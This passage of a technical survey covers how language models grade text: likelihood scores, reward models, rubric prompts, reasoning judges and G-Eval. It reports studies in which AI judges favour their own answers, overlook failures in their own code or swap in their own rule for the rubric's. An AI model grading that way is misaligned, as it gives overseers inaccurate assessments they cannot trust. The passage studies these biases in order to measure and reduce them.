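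Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* that sentences with the same meaning can differ in likelihood just because of their word order or structure.

Research on reward models shows how badly this can go wrong after training. A reward model scores responses so that developers can train chat models to produce better ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds. An explicit reward model computes a number from the language model's internal representation of the whole response. An implicit one uses the log-probability of the response:

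$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the trained model, π<sub>ref</sub> is usually the same model before training, and β is a positive constant. The reward measures how much training has raised the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$.

In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds of model then ranked those responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1, but the implicit models fell to about 0.02, which means they ranked nearly every pair backwards. Razin and colleagues' analysis suggests that this happens because raising the probability of one word takes probability away from other words that could fill the same place, including its synonyms.

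The differences were smaller with ordinary training data. The next table shows how often each kind ranked the better response first, averaged over six models with up to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat responses | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
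| Maths | Similar maths responses | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The implicit models did better when they moved from chat to maths and code, so log-probabilities don't always generalize worse. The results also don't apply directly to GPTScore, which uses a model without training it to grade. But Razin and colleagues found that the gap remained when they removed π<sub>ref</sub>, which reduces the implicit reward to a scaled log-probability. They also tried a reward based on the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. Its results resembled those of the explicit models, which suggests that this probability depends less on exact wording.

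Another of their experiments is more favourable to likelihood-based scoring, because it shows that a model can grade well by probability even if it can't write a good answer. They trained a small model to prefer valid Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its log-probabilities identified the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model couldn't generate a single valid route.

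### Changing the aspect in the prompt

GPTScore's prompts for fluency and factuality differ by only a few words, while the article in the prompt may have hundreds. Suppose two summaries have average log-probabilities of −1.10 and −1.30 with the fluency prompt, and −1.05 and −1.26 with the factuality prompt. Both scores rise, but the first summary still ranks higher. To reverse the order, the factuality prompt would have to raise the second summary's score by over 0.20 more than the first's.

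A direct test would score the same summaries with both prompts and correlate the two sets of scores. A correlation close to 1 would mean that the two prompts ranked the summaries almost identically. The available evidence is less direct. Fu and colleagues found that naming the aspect raised correlations with human ratings by only 0.01 to 0.02. This is consistent with nearly identical rankings but doesn't prove them, since a ranking can change without getting closer to the human one.

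Different correlations for different aspects don't show that the prompt is working. Liu and colleagues compared a single likelihood score per summary with human ratings of all four SummEval aspects. With FLAN-T5-XL, the Spearman correlation was 0.550 for consistency, 0.402 for relevance, 0.389 for fluency and 0.248 for coherence. Each summary's score was the same for every aspect, so the differences came entirely from the human ratings.

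### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether people prefer more probable text. They selected 100 machine-written continuations with a wide range of log-probabilities and had 146 crowd workers rate them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with total log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap.

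The most probable texts tended to be repetitive. When the prompt was the start of a news story about the Atlanta Falcons American football team, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 was reasonable, but one with −14 soon began to repeat the prompt word for word. For a prompt about a phone menu, the continuation at −229 was gibberish, the one at −86 was reasonable, and the one at −23 also repeated the prompt.

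Every continuation in the paper's main experiment was 30 tokens long. If the texts discussed here were the same length, ratings were highest at an average log probability of about −1.9 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.14. The repetitive Falcons text would have averaged −0.47, a typical probability of 0.63.

Repetition scores well because a phrase that has already appeared is easy to predict. In SummEval's garbled palace summary, "caught on camera camera camera", the third "camera" may therefore get a much higher probability than the second.

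The exact turning point shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the study used GPT-2, an old and small model, and each point on the published curve averages the ratings of just five texts. Over 99.5% of the model's random samples had log-probabilities below the turning point, so the drop in quality above it rarely affected random sampling. The drop matters more when a developer generates many candidates and keeps the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues note that in machine translation, searching harder for the most probable output eventually makes the translations worse.

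In summarization, the equivalent failure would probably be copying. A summary that repeats the article's opening sentences is very probable given the article, and subtracting the prior wouldn't correct this, because the copied text is much more probable with the article than without it.

### Likelihood-based evaluators and their own model family

When a model writes a text, it mostly picks tokens it gives high probabilities. An evaluator that uses the same model will therefore tend to score that text highly. Liu and colleagues tested this with summaries of 500 articles from CNN/Daily Mail and 500 from XSum. The summaries came from versions of BART, T5, GPT-2, GPT-3, FLAN-T5 and Cohere, and the 20 evaluators used the same models.

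The evaluators generally gave their highest scores to summaries from their own model. T5 and BART evaluators also favoured other models from their own family. Differences in quality can't explain this pattern, because all the evaluators scored the same summaries. The effect was weaker when the evaluators compared summaries with a reference instead of the article.

The evaluators' preferences depended on training data as well as model type. T5 evaluators trained on XSum preferred summaries from BART models trained on XSum to those from T5 models without that training. The apparent preference for a model family may therefore be partly a preference for a familiar style. Liu and colleagues present most of these results as heatmaps, which don't show how often the bias would change the ranking of two systems. They recommend against evaluating a text with the model that wrote it.

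Subtracting the prior would probably remove only part of this bias. A summary that a model wrote from an article is probable under that model in general and especially probable given that article, so both terms are high.

### Familiar text and prompted judges

A prompted judge may favour probable text even though it doesn't use the text's probability as its score. Ohi and colleagues call this likelihood bias. They put the human and model ratings of each text on a common scale, subtracted the human rating from the model's, and computed the Spearman correlation between this difference and the text's log-probability. A positive correlation means the model overrates probable texts and underrates improbable ones. They used probability-weighted ratings, so strictly speaking they tested the verdict probability.

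GPT-3.5's bias was 0.38 for data-to-text and 0.43 for grammar correction, while Llama2-13B's was 0.17 and 0.21. OpenAI didn't provide GPT-3.5's log-probabilities, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama2's for both models. This means GPT-3.5 was overrating text that was probable under a different model. On data-to-text, GPT-3.5's bias was 0.43 for relevance but 0.26 for fluency, which makes sense because fluent text really is more probable.

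Noise in the model's ratings wouldn't produce these positive values. If a model gave random ratings, subtracting the human ratings would make the correlation negative wherever people preferred probable texts.

To reduce the bias, Ohi and colleagues put eight strongly biased cases in the prompt, each with its human rating, and compared the results with those from eight random examples. For data-to-text, Llama2's bias fell from 0.17 to 0.02, but GPT-3.5's fell only from 0.38 to 0.32. GPT-3.5's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.58. For fluency, its bias rose from 0.26 to 0.29 while its correlation improved from 0.41 to 0.55, so the examples must have helped in some way besides reducing the bias.

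#### Self-preference

Likelihood bias could explain why judges sometimes favour their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested eight models on pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of about 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models. Three of the models slightly underrated their own answers.

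This measure may exaggerate the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so an unbiased judge that had trouble with close cases might also favor the answer that looked like the stronger model's.

Wataoka and colleagues then looked at perplexity, which is the exponential of minus the average log-probability. An average of −0.70 gives a perplexity of about 2, and lower values mean the text is more familiar to the model. Four of the six open models they analysed favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Whether the judge had written the answer itself made little difference for these four. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that the underlying bias is towards familiar text.

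The evidence for this has gaps. Perplexities were unavailable for GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference. One of the four models, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured low-perplexity text but slightly underrated its own answers. The paper suggests combining several judges and giving each one less weight on text that is familiar to it, but doesn't test this.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) goes too far when it describes language-model evaluators as effectively equating quality with likelihood. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared a judge's preferences with differences in log-perplexity, using pairs of answers in different languages, and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4. Perplexity would then account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in the judge's preferences.

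#### Newer judges

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to decide whether each answer met specific requirements. In two of the three benchmarks, a program could check whether the verdict was right, so those results didn't depend on human raters.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5's own programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly judged 38% of those failures to be passes. For programs by unrelated models, the rate averaged 1.9%, so GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure of its own. Part of the gap arises because mistakes by stronger models are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with each of three strong models on tests that both models had failed, the ratio fell but was still between 5 and 12. Most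 other judges had much smaller ratios, and a few had none above 1.

Pombal and colleagues also examined perplexity for nine judges with public weights. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the self-preference ratio fell from 1.03 for the most familiar quarter of texts to 0.17 for the least familiar. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, it rose from 0.94 to 1.51, but the confidence interval for 1.51 runs from 0 to 5.49. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether perplexity explains self-preference.

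Self-recognition gave a clearer result. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 when judges identified a program as their own and 0.72 when they didn't. This seems to conflict with Wataoka and colleagues' finding that authorship made little difference, although a judge may recognize its own text partly because the text is familiar.

#### Reducing the bias

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends reserving one model family for evaluation, or taking a majority vote that excludes any judge related to the system being tested. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among five judges from different families was at least as accurate as the individual judges and reduced self-preference, but didn't eliminate it.

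Developers can combine likelihood-based evaluators, but they can't simply average the log-probabilities, because models split text into different tokens and differ in how high their probabilities usually are. Developers first have to convert each evaluator's scores to ranks or put them on a common scale.

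## How direct prompting produces a rating

With direct prompting, the score depends partly on the prompt's wording and partly on how a program turns one or more written answers into a number.

### The parts of a judge prompt

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, divide a judge prompt into four parts: a description of the task, a definition of the aspect with rating criteria, the text to be graded, and a closing sentence that asks for the rating. Most prompts also contain the source. Longer ones add a reference answer or a rubric, which describes what each score means. Here is an invented prompt for one of the palace summaries:

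| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task description | Read a news article and a summary of it, then rate the summary. |
| Aspect | Factual consistency: does the article support every claim in the summary? |
| Rubric | 5: it supports every claim. 3: a minor detail is wrong. 1: the main claim is false. |
| Source | (the article) |
| Text to be graded | Guard faints at palace |
| Output format | Explain your rating briefly. Then write "Result:" and a whole number from 1 to 5. |

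A program searches the answer for "Result:" and stores the number that follows. This step fails if the model leaves out the marker, writes "4 or 5", or refuses to answer. In one test in *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined to rate a quarter of the items for relevance, while another declined none. Counting refusals as formatting errors hides the fact that the judge refused. Dropping the refused items leaves the remaining items unrepresentative, because refused items tend to differ from the rest, for instance by covering sensitive medical topics.

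### From GEMBA to a rubric-based judge

GEMBA, which Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann introduced in 2023, prompted GPT models to score translations from 0 to 100. The prompt named the two languages and defined 0 as no meaning preserved and 100 as perfect meaning and grammar. It then gave the source sentence, the translation and, in some versions, a human reference. The prompt did not define intermediate scores such as 70, so these depended on the model's own standard.

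In a later version, *GEMBA-MQM V2* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2025), GPT-4.1-mini lists the errors in each segment and labels them critical, major or minor. A program then subtracts 25 points for each critical error, 5 for each major error and 1 for each minor error, or 0.1 if the minor error is in punctuation. The developer sets these penalties, and the model only has to find and classify the errors.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, also breaks the grade into smaller decisions. Each criterion in a rubric tests one thing, and some criteria describe mistakes. Five models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, grade every response in a fixed machine-readable structure, and the program retries failed calls up to three times. This almost eliminates errors in extracting the verdicts, although the verdicts themselves can still be wrong.

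### Rubrics and reference answers

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) measured the effects of rubrics and references on BIGGEN-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks with hand-written criteria. Each response's score is the average of five ratings. Self-agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha across those five ratings.

| Prompt contains | GPT-4o, correlation with people | GPT-4o, self-agreement | Llama 3.1 70B, correlation with people | Llama 3.1 70B, self-agreement |
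|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference | 0.666 | 0.908 | 0.641 | 0.806 |
| Rubric only | 0.638 | 0.921 | 0.581 | 0.824 |
| Reference only | 0.591 | 0.909 | 0.555 | 0.807 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.896 | 0.346 | 0.758 |

The rubric helped more than the reference, and removing both hurt the weaker model more. GPT-4o's self-agreement barely changed even when its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.666 to 0.487, so a judge can be consistent while applying the wrong standard.

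The rubric doesn't have to be long. Descriptions of scores 1 and 5 alone worked at least as well as descriptions of all five.

### One answer or the average of several

A model's *temperature* setting controls how randomly it chooses tokens. At temperature 0 the model uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. At temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Greedy decoding should give the same rating every time, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists reasons answers from an online service may still vary, including rounding differences and how the provider batches requests.

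Greedy ratings also agree less well with human ratings than combined sampled ratings do. With the full prompt, Yamauchi and colleagues found a correlation with human ratings of 0.635 for GPT-4o's greedy ratings, 0.648 for the median of five sampled ratings, and 0.666 for their mean. If a model gives "4" and "5" similar probabilities, greedy decoding always returns the same one, while the mean of several samples falls between them. The mean of five whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 can take 21 different values.

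A model can give the same text very different ratings when asked repeatedly. Junczys-Dowmunt shows ten gradings of one translated headline at a temperature of 0.4: five of −6, three of −11, one of −50 and one of −55. The method discards scores more than two standard deviations from the mean, which removes the −55 but keeps the −50. It then sorts the remaining scores from best to worst and weights them 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The weighted average is −8.5, compared with −12.6 for a plain average of the same nine scores.

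The weights favour lenient gradings because models often report errors that aren't there. In this example, though, the harsh gradings may have been more accurate, because the German version turned "water" and "center" into a "water centre" and left out the exhibition that the headline was about.

On translations from a 2024 competition, the combined score had an average correlation of 0.728, and single runs had 0.716 to 0.723. The gain was small for ten times as many calls, and it came mainly from comparing individual segments. Two single runs ranked the English–German translation systems better than the combined score did.

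Averaging can't protect against changes to the model. Junczys-Dowmunt got good results from GPT-4o in December 2024 but much worse ones in May 2025, and recovered the original results only by going back to an older version that doesn't change.

It also does not remove a model's biases, which is a reason to combine different models. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity. Combining three models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity.

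### Explanations before and after the score

Chiang and Lee tested four ways of asking ChatGPT for a rating on SummEval, averaging 20 sampled answers per summary. "Score only" demanded a bare number, while "free text" asked how good the summary was on a given scale and left the form of the answer open. "Rate-explain" asked for a number followed by reasons, and "analyze-rate" asked for the reasons first. These are the Pearson correlations with human ratings:

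| Request | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.347 |
| Free text | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.434 |
| Rate-explain | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.498 |
| Analyze-rate | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.524 |

The idea that analysis improves the rating can't explain the results in the two middle rows. In rate-explain, the model writes the number before its reasons, so the reasons can't affect the number. Free-text answers mostly contained only a number, like the score-only answers.

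Chiang and Lee suggest that a model told to explain its rating tends to pick one that is easier to justify. Asking for only a number may also have made the 20 samples too similar for averaging to help much. Their temperature tests fit this second explanation. Lowering the temperature, which makes samples more alike, sharply reduced the correlations for a score-only prompt but hardly changed them for the prompts that asked for reasons.

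Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, repeated the comparison with GPT-3.5 and found the same order, with averages of 0.40 for score only, 0.45 for rate-explain and 0.52 for analyze-rate. At temperature 0, analyze-rate dropped to 0.43, so much of its advantage seems to come from averaging varied answers.

Having the model explain its reasoning before it gives a score adds little when the prompt contains a good rubric. With both a rubric and a reference in the prompt, Yamauchi and colleagues measured 0.666 for GPT-4o with reasoning before the score and 0.664 without it. When they removed both the rubric and the reference, the figures were 0.487 with reasoning and 0.422 without.

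### Reasoning models as evaluators

Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for one. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared these models with similar models that lack this training. The summarization columns below show Kendall correlations averaged over SummEval's four aspects, and the translation columns show Pearson correlations for English–German.

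| Reasoning model / counterpart | Summaries, reasoning | Summaries, counterpart | Translation, reasoning | Translation, counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 0.351 | 0.399 | 0.364 | 0.490 |
| R1 Llama 70B / Llama 3.3 70B | 0.315 | 0.375 | 0.421 | 0.590 |
| R1 Qwen 32B / Qwen2.5 32B | 0.355 | 0.393 | 0.388 | 0.521 |
| R1 Llama 8B / Llama 3.1 8B | 0.174 | 0.228 | 0.310 | 0.476 |
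| o3-mini, high effort / GPT-4o-mini | 0.337 | 0.346 | 0.577 | 0.410 |

Only o3-mini beat its counterpart, and only on translation. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased the English–German correlation from 0.471 to 0.577 but left summarization practically unchanged.

In three of the five pairs, the reasoning model did worse on factual consistency than its non-reasoning counterpart. For example, o3-mini scored 0.242 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.430. DeepSeek-R1, however, did much better than DeepSeek-V3 (0.565 against 0.331), perhaps because checking claims is a step-by-step job.

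The pairs also differ in more than reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the size of o3-mini or GPT-4o-mini, so Larionov and colleagues had to assume that the two were comparable. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using small Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning on or off. Its judges picked the better of two answers instead of writing ratings. Reasoning helped most with maths and code, and gave small gains or losses on safety and knowledge questions. In some of the failures, the reasoning included considerations irrelevant to the question.

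*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from reasoning. Adding seven worked examples to a non-reasoning judge's prompt took 4.5 times as much computation as turning reasoning on, and improved accuracy less than half as much.

The most recent of these tests found no benefit from more reasoning effort. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked their ten models whether answers to 600 difficult exam questions were correct. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, and switching from medium to low reasoning effort changed it by only about 0.1 percentage points. However, the prompt included the correct answer, so the models only had to compare two answers. Agreement among the models also determined the true label for 553 of the 600 items, which makes their high accuracy less surprising.

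The results suggest that reasoning is worth the extra computation when a judge has to work something out, such as whether a program runs correctly, but much less so when the prompt already contains the answer.

### Ties

Written ratings tend to cluster on a few values. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that SummEval's human raters saw five summaries of an article side by side. A judge that grades one summary per call has nothing to compare it with, so if three summaries are all fairly good, it may give all three a 4. Weaker judges can be even less fine-grained. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which concerns Thai bar-exam essays, reports that one failure pattern was using only a few points of the scale.

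Suppose people rate five summaries from 1 to 5, and two evaluators grade the same summaries. For each summary, the first evaluator writes one rating, and the second averages five sampled ratings.

| Summary | People | Single rating | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4.6 |

Five summaries make ten pairs. The single ratings put seven pairs in the right order and tie the other three (B with C, B with D, and C with D), so Kendall's τ is 7/10 = 0.70. The averages have no ties and put nine pairs in the right order, but they wrongly rank C above D, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80.

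The tie-adjusted version, τ<sub>b</sub>, reverses the result. For the single ratings, it divides by the geometric mean of the number of untied pairs in each list:

$$\tau_b = \frac{7}{\sqrt{10 \times 7}} \approx 0.84$$

The averages still get 0.80. Whether the evaluator with ties looks better or worse depends on which version of τ a researcher reports.

If an evaluator gives every summary of an article a 4, τ is 0 and τ<sub>b</sub> is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. A researcher computing sample-level correlations then has to drop the article or count its correlation as zero. Ties also prevent a developer from choosing the best of several drafts when three share the top score. Averaging more samples breaks many ties, and G-Eval's probability weighting does so without repeated sampling.

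### Grading accuracy without rewarding probable text

In the earlier worked example, "skids" and "faints" got the same likelihood-based score, although only "faints" made the summary false. A written rating doesn't depend directly on the probability of either word. Under the rubric in the invented prompt, the summary with "skids" should get a 5 and the one with "faints" a 1, however improbable the words are.

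Hu and colleagues tested whether judges can make such distinctions. They used GPT-4 to damage 1,000 texts in 18 ways and had GPT-3.5 rate the texts on 11 aspects before and after the damage. The table shows how far the average rating fell for some combinations of damage and aspect. Non-contradiction means the text doesn't conflict with its source.

| Change to the text | Fluency | Coherence | Grammar | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
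|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon phrases | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A sentence deleted | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Word changes such as replacing "buy" with "procure" lowered the non-contradiction rating by only 0.07, while false statements lowered it by 3.68. GPT-3.5 was clearly doing more than penalizing unexpected words, although the research on likelihood bias found that familiar wording can still raise a rating.

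### Confusing one aspect with another

The same table shows that GPT-3.5 didn't rate the aspects independently. Conflicting facts lowered the fluency rating by 2.80 points, although a false sentence such as "Apple is the best brand" is fluent. Spelling mistakes lowered the non-contradiction rating by 1.22. Other changes barely affected the ratings they should have lowered. Reordering the sentences lowered coherence by only 0.15 points, and deleting one lowered informativeness by only 0.11.

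GPT-4 detected damage to the aspect it was grading better than GPT-3.5 did, but damage to other aspects also affected its ratings more. More detailed definitions hardly changed GPT-3.5's ratings. The models still confused aspects when Hu and colleagues left the criterion blank, so the confusion probably comes from a default way of grading. Telling the model to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and unreliably.

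On SummEval, GPT-3.5's ratings of one aspect sometimes correlated better with human ratings of a different aspect than of the same one, which makes correlations for individual aspects hard to interpret. A high correlation for fluency, for example, may partly reflect a general impression of quality. Researchers can check for this by correlating the judge's ratings of each aspect with the human ratings of all of them.

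A judge's overall grade can also differ from what its ratings on individual criteria would predict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a test in which these ratings explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts but only 10% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. In the Thai bar-exam study, one small model gave high marks whenever the final answer was correct, regardless of the legal reasoning, and another gave low marks whenever a decisive citation was missing, even if the answer was correct.

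### Why an explanation doesn't prove the rubric was followed

A judge's explanation can read well without describing how the judge arrived at its score. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed either didn't evaluate the explanations or checked only qualities such as coherence and stability, not whether they were faithful. In rate-explain, the explanation can't have produced the score, because the score comes first. When the analysis comes first, it can influence the score, and one way to test whether it does would be to alter the analysis and see whether the score changes.

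A model's explanation of its rating is more useful for finding mistakes than for confirming that there are none. For example, Hu and colleagues read GPT-3.5's analyses and found that some commented on other aspects when they were supposed to cover only one.

Newer models also replace the rubric's rule with a plausible one of their own. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a rubric that required output in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrongly accepted an English answer because it matched the language of the user's request. The paper also describes Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly rejecting an answer that described the required software filter, because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter necessary.

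Changing the rubric and observing the scores gives better evidence of how a judge rates than reading its explanations. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to the rubric's levels, so that the description of the best answer got the lowest number, and then converted the verdicts back. If a judge followed the descriptions, its converted verdicts would match its original ones as often as its verdicts match when it grades the same text twice with the rubric unchanged. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement was never higher than that baseline, and the reversal affected every judge to some extent. Larger models were not always less affected, as the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 lost more agreement than the 27-billion version on four of five benchmarks.

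An ordinary program can exactly check many criteria about form or the order of items, without a language model. In *RubricEval* (2026), GPT-4o judged criteria about form correctly only 67.0% of the time, and those about order 61.3% of the time.

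## Using the probability of the verdict instead of the stated rating

This method asks the model directly for a grade, then computes a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible grades. Unlike with GPTScore, replacing "slips" with "skids" in a summary changes this score only if it changes how likely the model is to give each grade.

### G-Eval

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) addresses two problems that produce ties in written ratings. On some tasks, models gave most texts the same number, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also usually wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals.

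A G-Eval prompt contains a task description, a definition of the aspect and a numbered list of evaluation steps. The model writes the steps itself, in response to an earlier prompt that ends with "Evaluation Steps:". For coherence, they say to find the article's main points, compare the summary with them, and assign a score. The article and the summary come next, followed by a short form marked "scores ONLY", so the next token should be a digit. The score is the expected rating:

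$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Here $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ are the possible ratings and $p(s_i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to rating $s_i$. Two invented texts show the effect:

| | P("3") | P("4") | P("5") | Most probable rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.20 |
| Text B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.65 |

With greedy decoding, the model would write "4" for both texts. Their expected scores differ because the second most probable rating is 5 for text A and 3 for text B.

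The formula assumes that the probabilities of the ratings add up to 1. If the model gave a tenth of its probability to a word such as "The", text A's score would drop to 3.78 for a reason unrelated to quality. Dividing by the total probability of the valid ratings prevents this. The expected score also doesn't show how certain the model is. A text scores 4 whether the model puts all its probability on 4 or splits it evenly between 3 and 5.

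Researchers still use this calculation. It appears in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026). *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) applies it to language learners' essays, which GPT-4.1 and two open models rate from 0 to 9 on each aspect.

#### Sampling when there are no probabilities

GPT-4 didn't provide token probabilities in 2023, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 ratings per text at a temperature of 1 and used the share of each rating as its probability. The resulting score is the average of the 20 written ratings. G-Eval's best-known results, those with GPT-4, therefore come from repeated direct prompting.

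For texts A and B, an average of 20 samples would typically differ from the expected score by about 0.13, which is accurate enough to rank the two correctly almost every time. If their expected scores were only 0.1 apart, the averages would put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

#### What each part contributes

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured the correlation with human ratings on SummEval. The table averages their figures for the four aspects. The paper's own averages for GPT-4 don't match those figures. For example, it gives the headline Spearman correlation as 0.514, but it should be 0.536.

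| Version | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, full method | 0.536 | 0.443 |
| GPT-4, without probabilities | 0.519 | 0.462 |
| GPT-4, without evaluation steps | 0.520 | 0.431 |
| GPT-4, bare request for a score | 0.465 | 0.382 |
| GPT-3.5, full method | 0.409 | 0.323 |
| GPT-3.5, without probabilities | 0.347 | 0.317 |

Probability weighting raised the Spearman correlation by 0.06 for GPT-3.5 but by less than 0.02 for GPT-4. Only the GPT-3.5 version used real token probabilities. For GPT-4, a proper task description and definition of the aspect being rated mattered more than the weighting.

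GPT-4's Kendall correlation was higher without the weighting. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which count neither for nor against an evaluator in their calculation. τ<sub>b</sub> was also higher without the weighting in the earlier example with five summaries.

The evaluation steps are the least dependable part. In Chiang and Lee's tests with ChatGPT, the steps raised the Pearson correlation for coherence from 0.344 to 0.450 but lowered it for fluency from 0.361 to 0.319. On Topical-Chat, a dialogue dataset, they made no significant difference for three qualities and gave worse results for the fourth. Chiang and Lee point out that the steps often just paraphrase the criteria already in the prompt.

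G-Eval using GPT-4 agreed more closely with SummEval's raters than GPTScore using GPT-3.5 did, but the difference in models makes this a poor test of the two methods.

Probability weighting doesn't remove a judge's biases, because a bias that changes the rating also changes the probabilities. Liu and colleagues used G-Eval to compare news summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5. On average, GPT-4 scored the GPT-3.5 summaries higher even where people preferred the freelancers' work. The human judges hardly agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so the evidence for a bias is weak.

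### The probability of "yes"

A developer can also ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the summary is coherent. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the expected score is the probability of "yes". Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, calculate it like this:

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_{yes}} q(v)}{\sum_{v \in V_{yes}} q(v) + \sum_{v \in V_{no}} q(v)}$$

Here $q(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at the answer position. The sets $V_{yes}$ and $V_{no}$ contain the different ways of writing each answer, such as "Yes" and "yes". Dividing by the total for both answers removes the effect of any other tokens.

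Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*, use a different formula, partly because OpenAI returned probabilities for only the five most probable tokens:

$$\text{Implicit Score} = \max\big(p(\text{yes}),\; 1 - p(\text{no})\big)$$

In this formula, $p(\text{yes})$ and $p(\text{no})$ are plain sums over those five tokens. The two can't add up to more than 1, so the maximum is always $1 - p(\text{no})$. The formula therefore counts every token except "no" as a "yes". If "no" isn't among the top five tokens, the text gets a perfect score of 1.

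The choice of formula can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

| | P("yes") | P("no") | Other tokens | "Yes" alone | Gulati and Wunder | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Text B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Text B wins if the score is the unadjusted probability of "yes", and text A wins under the other two formulas.

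#### Written scores against yes-or-no probabilities

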